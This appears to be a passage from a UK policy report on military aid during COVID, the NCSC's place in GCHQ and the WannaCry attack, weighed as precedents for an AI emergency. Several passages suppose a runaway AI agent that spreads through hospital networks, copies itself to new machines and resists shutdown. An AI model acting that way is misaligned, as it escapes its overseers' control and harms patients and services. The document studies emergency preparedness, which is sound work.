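Similar delegation might not help much at the start of an AI emergency, because the first request to use military specialists against an AI agent would almost certainly count as novel and so would still go to ministers. Ministers could avoid this with a standing arrangement like the one for bomb disposal.

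### Testing vans, laboratories and protective equipment

Mobile testing is an example of what the armed forces did well. The Department of Health and Social Care wrote the testing procedure and wanted a prototype mobile unit by 14 April 2020. A team of Royal Engineers worked over the Easter weekend to build one that could deliver the procedure. They considered shipping containers, train carriages and ice cream vans, chose a van with a tent, and demonstrated the prototype in London after three days.

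Each unit had a crew of 8 to 12 and could test up to 500 people a day. Crews trained for one day in Grantham and deployed the next. There were more than 200 units at the peak. Civilian contractors took them over between July and September 2020.

Wyatt reconstructed part of this history from request forms, which record what an authority wanted but not what the military then did. The forms list requests for more than 3,000 people to run the mobile units, but the ministry could not confirm from them how many turned up.

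Logistics was the other large task. Phillip Prosser, the brigadier commanding an Army logistics brigade, spent four months at NHS England's headquarters helping to distribute healthcare equipment (Prosser, 2025, *First Witness Statement of Major General Phillip Prosser*). About 500 personnel delivered protective equipment and 950 helped build the temporary Nightingale hospitals, according to the Ministry of Defence's *COVID Support Force*. Military logisticians also worked at a laboratory in Milton Keynes while its capacity grew from 300 to 30,000 tests a day. The ministry credits their support, but the laboratory was recruiting civilian staff at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the logisticians.

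In the second wave, the armed forces tried to leave civilians able to do the work without them. About 150 RAF personnel delivered and collected test kits in Birmingham. When Nottingham needed similar help, the military instead sent six people to train and organise volunteers. In October 2020, the Prime Minister directed the Ministry of Defence to help deliver mass testing in Liverpool, where troops left behind 32 civilian-run test sites and a trained workforce of more than 500.

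### The scientists who came by another route

Military biomedical scientists also checked a new type of Covid test and trained laboratory staff to use it. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, lent 25 scientists to public laboratories in four cities. Its analysts helped build the data hub for NHS Test and Trace, the contact-tracing service.

Another Dstl team prepared data on hospital admissions and deaths for the independent groups that modelled the epidemic. Dstl staff then combined between three and 15 forecasts into one estimate, which could reach decision-makers within hours. They used CrystalCast, software that Dstl had developed before the pandemic with money from an American defence agency. Williams told the inquiry that without that earlier work, the government would have had no way to combine the forecasts.

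Technical capacity could also go to waste. Public Health England asked Dstl for a testing laboratory in March 2020, and it was ready by mid-April, partly because the two organisations had run one together in Sierra Leone during the Ebola outbreak. But moving samples to it was difficult and civilian capacity was growing, so it never joined the national programme and tested the forces' own people instead.

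Wyatt explained that Dstl's help with testing and tracing did not go through the military aid process. Counts of military aid therefore leave out some of the pandemic's most technical defence work, just as they may leave out cyber help that goes through the NCSC. Dstl reviewed the modelling behind the NHS contact-tracing app and advised on its wording but gave no support on cyber risk, so the pandemic offers little evidence of how well the NCSC route works.

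### What MPs found

The House of Commons Defence Committee called the military contribution vital but thought the government could have used the forces' planning and crisis management skills earlier. It was surprised that ministers hadn't learned this from previous emergencies.

Most of the confusion the committee found was among civilians. It called it inexplicable that COBR met only four times between 24 January and 2 March 2020. The government then set up ministerial groups for different parts of the crisis, and by June it had replaced them with two new cabinet committees. MPs could not see why the government had abandoned the existing arrangements. Wallace, who attended one of the new committees, thought it worked very much like COBR.

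The ministry drew a similar lesson from a decade of helping other departments. According to Williams, a crisis needs an early and clear statement of which department leads, which ones support it and which senior official is responsible. He also reported that departments still used many information systems that were often incompatible. This inconvenienced people arranging mask deliveries, but in a cyber attack it could stop responders from sharing the evidence they need.

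The ministry itself judged the speed of military aid favourably. Major General Charles Stickland told the committee that the military aid process had worked extremely well because it made authorities explain why they couldn't get help elsewhere. The committee published no evidence from a hospital or council that had received troops. One recipient's view appears in a request form, in which Kirklees Council wrote that it had managed to open four test sites only because of military support. The council was asking for an extension at the time, so it had good reason to praise the support.

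Much of what the forces did in the first wave depended on having many disciplined people available at short notice, so MPs seem only half right in concluding that the forces' unique contribution was "mindset rather than manpower". Wyatt also passed on one view within the ministry, that military planners often lack the specialist knowledge of a department's own policy teams and could help those teams briefly but not replace them.

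The committee also warned that Defence must not become the default first responder whenever civilian bodies had failed to prepare, though it saw no stigma in asking for help in a crisis of this size. Bruce Mann, who once ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team, told MPs that unplanned calls for troops were a sign of failure. In its reply, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published in July 2021, the government agreed that national resilience was not the forces' core responsibility and called it a by-product of their job.

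### Cover for striking ambulance and border staff

Dependence on the military became a much more political issue in the winter of 2022–23, when ministers used troops to cover for striking ambulance and border staff. Critics objected that the government was treating the forces as routine spare labour. Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of the armed forces, said publicly in December 2022 that the forces were busy with their own work and not spare capacity.

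The government's own Resilience Framework, published the same month, described the use of troops for routine, non-emergency tasks as a sign of "policy failure, inadequate resilience planning or chronic underinvestment". Williams quoted the passage in his evidence to the inquiry.

Ministers cited the approval principles in their defence. These were described as robust and well defined in a written statement of 6 December 2022, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. A shortage of ambulance crews can satisfy them whatever its cause. The doctrine also allows the forces to help during strikes that affect safety. Troops had already stood in for striking firefighters in 2002–03, and hundreds of service personnel had supported ambulance services during the pandemic, a year before the statement.

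This is a good answer on patient safety, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. The principles include no test of whether the government could have prevented the shortage. That omission hardly matters in a flood, but in a public sector pay dispute ministers influence both the pay offer and the decision to send troops, so military cover can reduce the pressure on them to settle. Soldiers then bear the burden by losing training or time off. But a rule against covering strikes would leave patients to bear the consequences of a dispute they had no part in.

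Later strike support could be very small. During the Birmingham refuse dispute in April 2025, three military planners spent a week at the city council, where they did only planning (Pollard (2025), in *Birmingham City Council*). When an MP asked to see the request, the minister refused because the ministry does not normally publish such documents (Pollard (2025), in *Waste Disposal*). Outsiders therefore have no easy way to check whether an authority had exhausted the alternatives.

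### How much capacity is spare

Demand for military aid fell quickly after the pandemic, though it was still higher in 2022 than in 2019. In a letter of May 2022, Heappey ended the ministry's regular updates to Parliament because of the lack of activity, but offered to resume them if demand rose again.

The trend before the pandemic depends on what is counted. City AM's *Calls grow to end troop cuts to help British Army cope* published a different set of ministry figures, for requests received. These rose from 123 in 2016 to 157 in 2019, while the proportion carried out fell from 93% in 2016 to 55% in 2021. The two sets are inconsistent, because 55% of the 332 requests received in 2021 is about 180, yet the ministry also reported supporting 319 that year. It may count extensions or separate tasks differently. The figures are too rough to show whether civil authorities have become steadily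 more dependent. However, according to a House of Commons briefing reported by Statewatch, authorities were calling on the forces more often, including for work that others might be expected to do, at a time of cuts to public services.

In the 2017 edition of its doctrine, the Ministry of Defence said that the military was no longer a "last resort" and should be ready to help early in emergencies. The 2022 framework made it a last resort again and ruled out an enhanced role at home. It called for reservists to do more of this work. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended enlarging the active reserve by 20%, but only when funding allowed, most likely in the 2030s.

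*UK holds 1600 troops* (Allison, 2025) reported from a ministerial answer that about 1,600 personnel were on standby for civil emergencies in April 2025. Of these, 900 were in the Army's standby battalions, at extremely high readiness. The answer gave flood relief and driving fuel tankers as examples of their tasks. This reserve is useful for the physical effects of an AI emergency, such as hospitals needing runners or petrol stations needing deliveries, but the answer did not mention a cyber team.

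### What the pandemic does and doesn't show about AI

Civilians stayed in charge while the armed forces provided support on a very large scale. Contractors took over the testing vans, civilians ran the sites in Liverpool, and the health department controlled policy throughout. This is better evidence than the forces' description of their own role as "humble", since they could be expected to describe it that way.

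This kind of control was fairly easy to keep, though, because a health official doesn't need military training to see whether a testing van has arrived and how many people it has tested. In an AI emergency, the same official might not be able to tell whether a cyber team had removed an AI agent from a hospital network or merely lost track of it. The minister would still be formally in charge, but would depend heavily on the specialists to judge what to do and when it was safe to stop.

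It would also be much harder to raise large numbers of incident responders, because they cannot be trained in a day as the Army's testing crews could. Dstl's contribution is a closer comparison than the vans, because it depended on a few scientists who already had the skills, the software and working relationships with their civilian counterparts.

Military planners could still help a department organise its response, as they did in 2020, but the health department and NHS they supported then knew a great deal about disease. The government has not publicly named a lead department for a runaway AI agent, and whichever one ministers chose might not have enough experts of its own for the planners to support.

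## Why the National Cyber Security Centre was placed inside GCHQ

Ministers decided in 2015 to make the NCSC part of GCHQ, and the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced it that November.

Robert Hannigan, who was director of GCHQ when the decision was made, gives the fullest first-hand account of it in *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019). Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in January 2021 how the arrangement worked in practice. Both men helped to build the NCSC and think it a success, so the weaknesses they admit probably deserve more weight than their praise.

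### Fifteen organisations and very few experts

When the government began work on its first cyber security strategy in 2007, about 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role. Few of their staff had the technical knowledge to support the advice they were giving. As larger attacks began, it was also unclear which body would handle each one.

Only two parts of government recruited and kept cyber security specialists. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, part of MI5, mostly advised operators of essential services about terrorism but had a small cyber team. GCHQ's information security arm, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), had more expertise and helped protect civil government networks. It worked like a consultancy, and its government customers had mixed opinions of it. Many GCHQ staff saw a posting there as a step down from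 intelligence work.

The coalition government began a £650 million cyber security programme in 2010, and nearly 60% of the money went to GCHQ. The extra money led to more organisations. In 2013 the government set up a partnership for sharing threat information with companies, and a Centre for Cyber Assessment to judge how serious the threats were. It added a national response team, CERT-UK, in 2014.

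Companies found all this confusing. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told Hannigan that industry was getting advice from too many parts of government, and made the same complaint to Osborne. Surveys also indicated that companies' security had improved for a while and then stopped improving. Ministers concluded that encouragement wasn't enough and that the government would have to do more itself.

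### The options ministers rejected

Osborne chaired the cabinet committee that discussed a national centre in 2014 and 2015. The centre would handle major incidents, share information about threats, give expert advice and take steps to make the whole country harder to attack.

Many departments wanted to put the existing bodies in one building under a coordinator, as Australia was doing. Each department would have kept control of its own staff. Hannigan thought this might have improved coordination but fell well short of what ministers wanted. He had an interest in the outcome, because the alternative was to give the staff to GCHQ, the agency he led.

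Ministers could also have left most incidents to CERT-UK and similar bodies outside the intelligence agencies, and called on GCHQ only for the most sophisticated attacks by foreign states. The government had assumed for some years that it would work this way. In practice, GCHQ was detecting and defending against more and more advanced attacks. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, told Hannigan that many departments came to meetings about cyber incidents but most of the questions ended up with GCHQ.

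Hannigan thought foreign intelligence agencies would have found it hard to share secrets with a new and unfamiliar civil service body, however competent it was.

Departments worried about handing control to an agency with an unusual and secretive culture. The head of MI5, Andrew Parker, did most to change their minds by giving up his own cyber team. There was also resistance within GCHQ, where staff wondered how working in public would affect their careers, and even CESG was unsure it wanted responsibility for the whole country.

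The new centre absorbed CESG, CERT-UK, the Centre for Cyber Assessment and MI5's cyber team. All its staff became part of GCHQ, and its chief executive joined GCHQ's board. The centre had about 740 staff by early 2019 and about 1,000 by the time Martin gave evidence. On its website, the NCSC calls itself the national technical authority for cyber security.

The police stayed outside the NCSC because their independence made it inappropriate to put them under GCHQ's command. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads work against serious and organised crime, works closely with the NCSC but keeps its own chain of command.

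Osborne wanted the centre to feel different from a government department. Its headquarters is in a commercial building in Victoria, close enough to Whitehall for staff to attend COBR. Much of the work there is unclassified, and people on loan from private companies sit beside officials. Several hundred other staff work in GCHQ's secure buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere.

### What the NCSC can do in law

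The NCSC is legally part of GCHQ and has no Act of Parliament of its own. Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 sets out GCHQ's functions.

GCHQ has two functions. The first is to monitor, use or interfere with communications and the equipment that produces them. It may do this only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The second is to give advice and assistance on protecting information, which is not subject to these limits. Most of the NCSC's work falls under this second function.

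The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 widened GCHQ's advisory function. Previously, GCHQ could advise the armed forces, the government and organisations chosen under the Prime Minister's rules. It can now advise the general public and any organisation or person it thinks appropriate.

The NCSC's role of advice and assistance does not include giving orders. If an AI agent were loose in a hospital trust's network, NCSC staff could urge the trust to disconnect its servers and help it do so, but the trust would make the decision. NCSC staff would normally need the trust's permission even to examine the network.

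GCHQ has a stronger power under section 5 of the 1994 Act. A minister, usually the Foreign Secretary, can issue a warrant that makes it lawful to interfere with property without the owner's consent. If national security were at stake, this might let GCHQ disable a runaway agent on computers whose owners could not be reached in time. But a warrant has to specify the property, which would be difficult if the agent kept copying itself to new machines.

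The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* also make GCHQ the national incident response team for essential services and the UK's point of contact with other countries on network and information security. The NCSC carries out both roles.

The regulations require operators in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health to manage their cyber risks. Operators must report serious incidents to their regulator within 72 hours, and the regulator shares the report with the NCSC. The regulator can inspect an operator, order improvements and impose fines of up to £17 million. The NCSC advises regulators but has none of these powers. For hospitals in England, the regulator is the Health Secretary.

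When the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, it proposed that operators report to the NCSC and their regulator at the same time, but it still left enforcement to the regulators.

Hannigan and his colleagues had resisted suggestions that the NCSC become a regulator. They thought sector regulators understood their industries better, and that companies would tell the NCSC less if it could punish them. Martin saw some of this effect when European data protection rules brought large fines in 2018. After an attack, companies dealt with government more formally, and their lawyers attended more often.

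### Who the NCSC answers to

The NCSC's chief executive reports to the director of GCHQ, who reports to the Foreign Secretary. When Hannigan wrote, a Cabinet Office minister was responsible for the national cyber strategy and spoke for the NCSC in Parliament. Hannigan called the arrangement a work in progress.

Oversight is also divided. Ordinary parliamentary committees can question the NCSC's leaders in public about its open work. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers with access to classified material, examines its secret work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how GCHQ uses its intrusive powers. People who think GCHQ has acted unlawfully towards them can complain to a special tribunal.

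### Who leads at each level of incident

Since 2018 the NCSC and the police have sorted cyber incidents into six categories. Hannigan summarised the effects. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* describes who leads at the lower levels.

| Category | Effect | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1: national emergency | Lasting disruption to essential services, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers through COBR, while the NCSC coordinates the operational response |
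| 2: highly significant | Serious impact on much of the population, the economy or government | Usually the NCSC, with COBR if necessary |
| 3: significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or wider government | Usually the NCSC |
| 4: substantial | Threat to a medium-sized organisation | The NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5: moderate | Threat to a small organisation | Law enforcement |
| 6: localised | Attack on an individual | Local police |

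The category, like the choice of lead department, depends on the damage and not on whether people or AI agents caused it. When Hannigan wrote in 2019, the NCSC had not faced a category 1 attack, although the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 came close in scale.

Who leads the response can also depend on who is behind the attack. Martin told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that intelligence agencies and COBR take charge of a major attack by a foreign state. If the attackers are criminals within reach of Western police, law enforcement may be better placed to lead. Officials had learned from exercises to pass the coordinating role between the two, and he thought the system did this flexibly.

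A runaway AI agent would fit this scheme poorly, because the categories describe attacks and there might be no attacker to identify. Officials could presumably apply the categories to an accident, but they might lose time deciding whether the police, the intelligence agencies or the agent's developer should be at the centre of the response.

*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the year to 31 August 2026, the latest with figures available, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant (category 3 or above). The previous year, it received 1,727 reports, gave support in 429 cases and rated 204 incidents as nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*. There were 89 nationally significant incidents the year before that.

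It is unclear why the number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year when the NCSC received more reports. Martin warned MPs and peers in 2021 that such counts measure only how much the NCSC can handle. One very large incident can occupy staff who would otherwise have dealt with 100 small ones.

The fall from 204 to 80 is weak evidence that Britain has become safer. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reported that the NCSC managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the 12 months to May 2026, and that it linked about 75% of them to hostile states. This period largely overlaps with the one in the annual review, so most of these incidents must have fallen below the threshold for national significance, unless the NCSC counted them differently.

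### The arguments for keeping it in GCHQ

GCHQ collects intelligence on foreign attackers that a civil agency could not easily obtain. Martin called this a protective shield. An agency that watches attackers can notice when they pick new targets and warn those organisations, even if they were never on a list of critical organisations. During the pandemic, for example, small vaccine research institutions suddenly became targets. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that their systems might have been compromised.

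Such warnings are valuable, but it is unclear how many depended on secret intelligence. According to Constantin, most successful attacks that year still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. Companies don't need advice from an intelligence agency to install security updates that have been available for months.

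Intelligence is most useful against capable foreign states. It could help a great deal if one of them sent AI agents into hospital networks, because GCHQ might already know who had built the agents and what they were for. It would probably help less with a runaway agent from a British company. The company's own records would be a better guide to what the agent was doing, and the NCSC would need the company's cooperation to get those records quickly.

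Another reason to put the NCSC inside GCHQ was the shortage of skills. Britain had few people who could deal with advanced attacks, and most of them already worked for GCHQ. Dividing them between two agencies would have left both weaker. The merger did not end the shortage. In 2019 Hannigan still thought the NCSC depended too much on a few world-class experts, and it was struggling to recruit more. Because it is part of an intelligence agency, it can also employ very few foreigners. Martin assumed that the staff were all UK nationals, apart from a handful on loan from allied countries.

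Ministers put the NCSC in GCHQ largely because the experts were already there. The same reasoning doesn't favour GCHQ for AI, since much of the relevant expertise is in AISI and private companies. GCHQ may know more than anyone else in government about how an intruder moves through a network, but AISI may be better at judging how a particular model will behave when someone tries to shut it down.

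The NCSC also has good access to ministers. The long argument over Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the best public test of how they use its advice. The NCSC advised that Britain could manage the technical risk of using some Huawei equipment in its 5G mobile networks, and in January 2020 ministers allowed the company a share of up to 35%. American sanctions then made it impossible to check Huawei's products in the same way, so the NCSC changed its advice and the government excluded the company.

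Martin told the committee that he had never felt under real pressure to change a technical judgement. He also thought it right for ministers to overrule experts on ethical, diplomatic or commercial grounds. The Huawei case supports his claim that a technical lead inside an intelligence agency can advise ministers without taking decisions for them. But the government had months to consider that case, and the NCSC published dozens of pages of analysis that outsiders could criticise. In a fast-moving emergency, ministers would have to trust advice that nobody else had checked.

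Hannigan's point about allies is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Foreign signals intelligence agencies find it easier to share secrets with GCHQ than with a new department. Yet the United States, Britain's closest intelligence partner, set up its main civil cyber agency outside its intelligence agencies in 2018, and that agency regularly issues joint warnings with the NCSC. A civil body can work with allies if it has security-cleared staff and secure systems, although it may receive less of the most sensitive material.

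There is little evidence on whether the hybrid model produces better security overall. Martin admitted that the government had good data on its activity but very little on results. The NCSC and its partners cut the average life of a malicious website from over a day to 45 minutes, but much of the harm from these sites happens in the first hour. The United Nations' telecommunications agency ranked Britain top for cyber security while a Harvard index placed it much lower, and Martin thought both mostly measured strategies and spending. The case for the model therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who have worked in it.

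### Would a victim call an intelligence agency?

A company that asks the NCSC for help is inviting GCHQ to look at its network. The company might fear that GCHQ will keep its data, or that a regulator will learn of its failings. These worries were strong when ministers created the NCSC, because the American contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of GCHQ's surveillance two years earlier.

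Hannigan reported that industry was nevertheless "universally" in favour of a body with deep expertise, but he did not say how anyone had established this. Martin was a little more cautious, telling the committee that outright refusals of help were rare. Redcar council, for example, accepted GCHQ's help in 2020. Neither Hannigan nor Martin could count the victims who never asked for help.

The best answer to the worry about regulators is probably that the NCSC has no enforcement powers. Under a 2023 agreement, the NCSC does not share what a victim tells it with the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, unless the victim consents. The Commissioner also agreed to consider lower fines for organisations that work with the NCSC after an attack.

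The NCSC would find it harder to earn the trust of an AI company than that of a hospital that wants its systems back. The developer of a runaway agent might have to hand over the model and details of how it was trained, and could be liable for the damage. The developer might also suspect that an intelligence agency would like to use the model, and a promise not to inform regulators would do little to ease that suspicion.

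### Secrecy and the public front

The NCSC is much more open than the rest of GCHQ. It publishes technical advice, its experts write blogs and it invites criticism of its reasoning. Martin said the NCSC tested its advice this way, and that experts' objections had often led to changes. During incidents, when there was no time for public debate, an internal panel checked urgent technical advice at any hour.

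This answers the complaint about secrecy for general advice, but is less help to anyone who wants to examine how the NCSC spends its money or handled a particular incident. Part of its budget comes from the Single Intelligence Account, which funds MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and Hannigan acknowledged that the breakdown was opaque. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ, so it doesn't cover the NCSC. A civil agency would also keep many secrets, especially those of victims, but the public could ask it for documents and appeal against a refusal.

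Secrecy also slows warnings during an attack, because officials have to remove classified details before most companies can see them. After Hannigan left government, companies told him they were not convinced that information flowed both ways, or that the government released it quickly enough to be useful. The delay would matter much more against AI agents that can move through a network in minutes. But an outside agency would have to get the same intelligence from GCHQ first, so separation might make the delay worse.

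### A domestic service under the Foreign Secretary

Because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the Foreign Secretary is answerable for the help it gives English councils and hospitals. GCHQ comes under the Foreign Secretary because most of its older work concerns other countries. The arrangement is odd for domestic work, since the Foreign Secretary has no particular knowledge of the NHS or banking, and voters are unlikely to blame the Foreign Office when a hospital cancels operations.

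In its July 2020 report *Russia*, the Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the wider division of ministerial responsibility for cyber. It found that the Foreign Secretary was responsible for the NCSC, but the Home Secretary led the response to major cyber incidents. The Defence Secretary was responsible for offensive cyber, meaning operations against an adversary's computers. The culture secretary led on digital matters, and a Cabinet Office minister led on the cyber strategy. The committee called this an "unnecessarily complicated wiring diagram" and wanted the National Security Council to keep it under review.

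Martin gave the best defence of shared responsibility six months later. Cyber security involves diplomacy, crime, education and the protection of infrastructure, so he thought it natural for several ministers to decide together. He believed this collective discussion, which critics called a lack of ownership, worked well, and that ministers had given the NCSC steady support and money while leaving its experts to do their jobs.

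Hannigan also doubted that a dedicated cyber minister would help. Such ministers tend to be junior and cannot direct their own departments on cyber security, let alone anyone else's. Cameron had more success with a cabinet committee under a senior minister, first William Hague as Foreign Secretary and then Osborne. But that success depended on the individual ministers and their closeness to the Prime Minister.

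These answers work better for policy than for emergencies. Ministers can take months to agree a strategy, but someone has to decide within minutes whether to disconnect a payment system. The government's list of lead departments solves part of the problem, but it does not change who the NCSC reports to. If a Treasury minister wanted NCSC staff to concentrate on banks while the Health Secretary wanted them in hospitals, neither could give them that order, and the dispute would have to go to COBR.

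Moving the NCSC to the Cabinet Office would put it closer to the centre of emergency planning but would not guarantee clear leadership either. Its new minister would still need the Foreign Secretary's agreement to use GCHQ's intelligence, and departments would still be answerable for their own sectors. It would be simpler to name in advance the minister who decides which victims get scarce technical help first.

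### Software flaws that GCHQ keeps secret

The most serious objection is that an agency responsible for both cyber security and spying may be tempted to leave the public exposed. When GCHQ's researchers find an unknown flaw in software, they can tell the manufacturer, which can then fix it for everyone, or they can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on terrorists and hostile states.

In November 2018, GCHQ acknowledged that it did not disclose every flaw it found, and published its method for deciding which to disclose (GCHQ, 2018). It calls a flaw an "equity" and the method the Equities Process. GCHQ discloses flaws by default. It may keep one secret only if there is a clear and overriding national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

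A decision to keep a flaw goes through several stages:

1. An Equities Technical Panel of specialists examines it. They consider how useful it is for intelligence, how likely someone else is to find it, what damage it could do and whether anyone could fix it.
2. If the panel wants to keep the flaw, the case goes to the GCHQ Equity Board.
3. An oversight committee supervises the process, and the hardest cases go to the NCSC's chief executive.
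4. Officials review each decision to keep a flaw within 12 months, or sooner if they learn something new.

The NCSC always discloses flaws that outside researchers report to it, as Kevin Townsend noted. Researchers would soon stop reporting flaws if they thought GCHQ might use them. SecurityWeek pointed out that the disclosure process exempts flaws shared by American intelligence, so Britain does not consider disclosing them.

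ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* described the members of the three panels as industry experts, which is probably a misunderstanding. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained that the people deciding seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community, and said it wanted a wider range of people involved. SecurityWeek made a similar criticism and added that GCHQ does not have to publish reports on its decisions.

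The NCSC replied that separation from GCHQ would make matters worse. In a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, it argued that the other intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws anyway, and that a separate NCSC would be less likely to hear about them and would have less say in how they were handled.

This is a strong reply to the claim that moving the NCSC would stop GCHQ from keeping flaws, but a weaker defence of the present process. Parliament could give a separate NCSC a legal right to see every flaw and vote on it. At present, the NCSC's chief executive, who takes the hardest decisions, reports to the director of GCHQ, whose intelligence staff may want to keep the flaw. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a useful check because the role is independent and has access to classified cases, but the public still can't tell how many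 flaws GCHQ keeps or for how long.

GCHQ does disclose valuable software flaws. Lawfare discussed a case in which the NCSC told Microsoft about a major one. Attackers mainly use flaws that manufacturers have already fixed, rather than secret ones. But a single secret flaw can do exceptional damage if it leaks. WannaCry, for example, spread with the help of one that American intelligence had kept secret.

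AI makes it riskier for GCHQ to keep flaws secret, because a criminal with a capable model might find the same flaw a few weeks after GCHQ's researchers do. When the NCSC published its annual review in November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that people could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC is investing in AI tools to find these weaknesses.

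A review after 12 months looks too slow in these conditions. GCHQ could review its decisions every month, or run current AI models against the software and disclose any retained flaw they found. Neither change would require moving the NCSC out of GCHQ. Secret flaws should also lose intelligence value as manufacturers use AI to find and fix more flaws in their own software, which would make it easier for GCHQ to disclose them.

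### Civil agencies in Germany and France

Other democracies are divided on where to put their cyber experts. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security answers to the Interior Ministry and is separate from the intelligence services, although it grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office. France's agency, ANSSI, belongs to a secretariat under the prime minister and is deliberately kept apart from the services that carry out attacks. Both agencies also have regulatory powers that the NCSC lacks. Australia and Canada have arrangements closer to Britain's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment. Both parent agencies collect signals intelligence, as GCHQ does, but they answer to defence ministers instead of a foreign minister. Australia's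 experience supports Hannigan's view that sharing a building was not enough. In 2014 it opened the kind of shared centre that British ministers rejected, with each agency keeping its own staff, and in 2018 it moved the centre into its signals agency. Germany and France show that a country can have a capable technical lead outside its intelligence agencies, but both have had to set up joint centres where their civil experts meet the intelligence services and the military.

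## The WannaCry attack on the NHS in 2017

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between computers by itself, without anyone having to open an infected email. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and the attackers demanded payment in Bitcoin. They did not single out the NHS, but it was the worst-affected organisation in Britain.

The NCSC had officially opened only three months before the attack. It shared responsibility for the response with a government department, several NHS bodies and the police, so WannaCry is a useful test of divided leadership.

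The main independent account is *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care in England, wrote the official review, *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018). It differs from the National Audit Office's account on some dates and counts but agrees on the main events.

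### From infection to recovery

- Friday 12 May, late morning: the first NHS trusts reported problems.
- 1:06 pm: NHS England's emergency team heard of the attack. Four trusts had reported ransomware by about this time.
- 4 pm: with 16 trusts reporting attacks, NHS England declared a major incident.
- 4:55 pm: NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent out a bulletin on the ransomware and how to deal with it.
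- 6:45 pm: officials decided that NHS England would lead the response.
- Friday evening: a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry, which stopped it locking more devices.
- Saturday 13 May: the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired COBR. Five hospitals were sending some emergency patients elsewhere.
- Sunday 14 May: by the evening, 3,486 GP practices (family doctors' surgeries) had installed the software update that blocked WannaCry.
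- Tuesday 16 May: two hospitals were still diverting patients.
- Friday 19 May, 5:30 pm: NHS England declared the incident over.

The official reviews contain little about COBR's part. Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee at its hearing *Cyber-attack on the NHS* (2018) that under the COBR arrangements the government at first presented the attack to the public as a security incident. The NHS began giving its own public advice on Sunday, when patients needed to know whether to keep Monday's appointments.

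### The researcher who found the kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, who blogged as MalwareTech, worked for a private security firm and was supposed to be on holiday that week. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he recalled coming home from lunch at about 2:30 pm to find Britain's threat-sharing platform full of posts about NHS systems.

Hutchins saw that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. He routinely registered such addresses because connections from infected computers show how far an outbreak has spread. Unusually, WannaCry stopped if the address responded, which Hutchins did not know when he registered it.

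Opinions differ on how lucky this was. Researchers register such addresses so often that someone was bound to do it, according to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017). Sir Chris Wormald, the Department of Health's most senior official, similarly told the Public Accounts Committee that many people look for a technical fix as soon as an attack begins. The committee's chair thought the NHS had been lucky. Both views seem right, since many people were likely to look for a fix but could succeed only if the attackers had left something to find.

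A new version of WannaCry with a different address soon appeared. A security company registered that address too and stopped the new version, as Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported on 15 May.

### Scale and cost

The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection but still had problems, for instance because they had shut down their email as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 of the 7,454 GP practices, as well as eight other NHS organisations.

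NHS England recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first appointments. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer. Nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the diverted ambulances. Trusts reported no harm to patients, which is moderately reassuring, but they could report only harm they had noticed. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

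Officials at first declined to estimate the cost. Stevens told MPs that trusts would "sigh a bit" at more forms about an event the previous May. Sir Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, replied that a figure would help Parliament hold the NHS to account. Eight months later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost at £92 million:

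- £19 million for lost patient care, assuming that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week.
- £0.5 million for IT support during the attack, assuming that each of the 80 trusts needed one specialist for five days.
- £72 million for IT work in the weeks afterwards.

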